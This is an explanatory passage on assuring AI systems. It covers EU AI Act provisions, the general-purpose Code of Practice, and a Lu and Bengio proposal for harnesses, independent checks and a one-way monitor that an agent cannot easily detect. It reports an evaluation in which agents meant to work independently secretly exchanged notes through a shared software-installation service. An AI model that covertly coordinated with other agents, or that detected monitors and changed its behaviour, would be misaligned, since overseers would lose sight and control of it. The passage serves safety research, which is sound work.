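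Two of the Act's rules come close to treating a certificate as conditional. If a high-risk system keeps learning after release, its provider must reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs, the feedback that harmed the hospital's patients. Anyone who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties, so the earlier assessment doesn't simply carry over to the new use.

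The accompanying Code of Practice, drafted by independent experts and published by the European Commission in 2025, is a voluntary guide to the duties for general-purpose models. Its safety chapter asks developers of the most capable models to consider the software that others may foreseeably build around the model and the computing power available when it runs. This makes it harder to rely on tests of the model alone. But no developer can test every scaffold, and a program that only chooses roads for delivery vans would probably have few duties of its own under the Act.

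Lu and Bengio propose assuring the whole system. People set the goals, the limits and the harms to avoid. A scaffold plans and proposes actions, while a separate layer of software, the harness, controls the tools, permissions and network connections. Before any consequential action, a predictor such as the one in Scientist AI estimates the likely effects, and other checks confirm that the action is authorised and has the intended target. The harness can then allow the action, restrict it, ask for a new plan, refer the decision to a person or switch to a safer alternative.

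They also propose a monitor that receives copies of the agent's actions through a one-way channel. The monitor can't send the agent queries or change its inputs, so a capable agent is less likely to detect it and change its own behaviour. The monitor reports separately to a person or an independent control.

Their list of failures from recent incidents suggests why they don't rely on the model alone. Of the ten types of failure, they place two mainly in the model, five mainly in the system around it, and three in both. In OpenAI's evaluations, for example, agents that were supposed to work independently found that they could leave one another notes in a shared service for installing software. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Testing each agent alone would not have revealed what the agents could do by sharing messages.

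In this scheme, developers can certify a system at different levels. They might assess a model first, then the model with its scaffold and tools, and then treat that combination as one component of a larger system. This fits the idea of a conditional guarantee, since each new layer can supply conditions that the guarantee for the layer inside it depends on. But the proofs about combining safe components apply at every level, so developers need a new assessment each time they add a layer.

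Lu and Bengio propose a design but don't test it. Its strength would depend on how different the checks are. If three checks each miss 10% of harmful actions and their mistakes are independent, only 0.1% get past all three. But if all three rely on a predictor that misjudges 5% of harmful actions, at least 5% may get through. Lu and Bengio therefore recommend varied and partially independent checks, but nobody has measured how independent such checks would be in practice.

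In his introduction to an interview with Bengio for the *80,000 Hours* podcast, Robert Wiblin reports that Bengio now believes developers can turn Scientist AI's predictor into a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. The proof by Bengio and colleagues excludes agentic scaffolds, so a guarantee for such an agent would need a separate proof covering how the scaffold chooses plans and which tools it can use.
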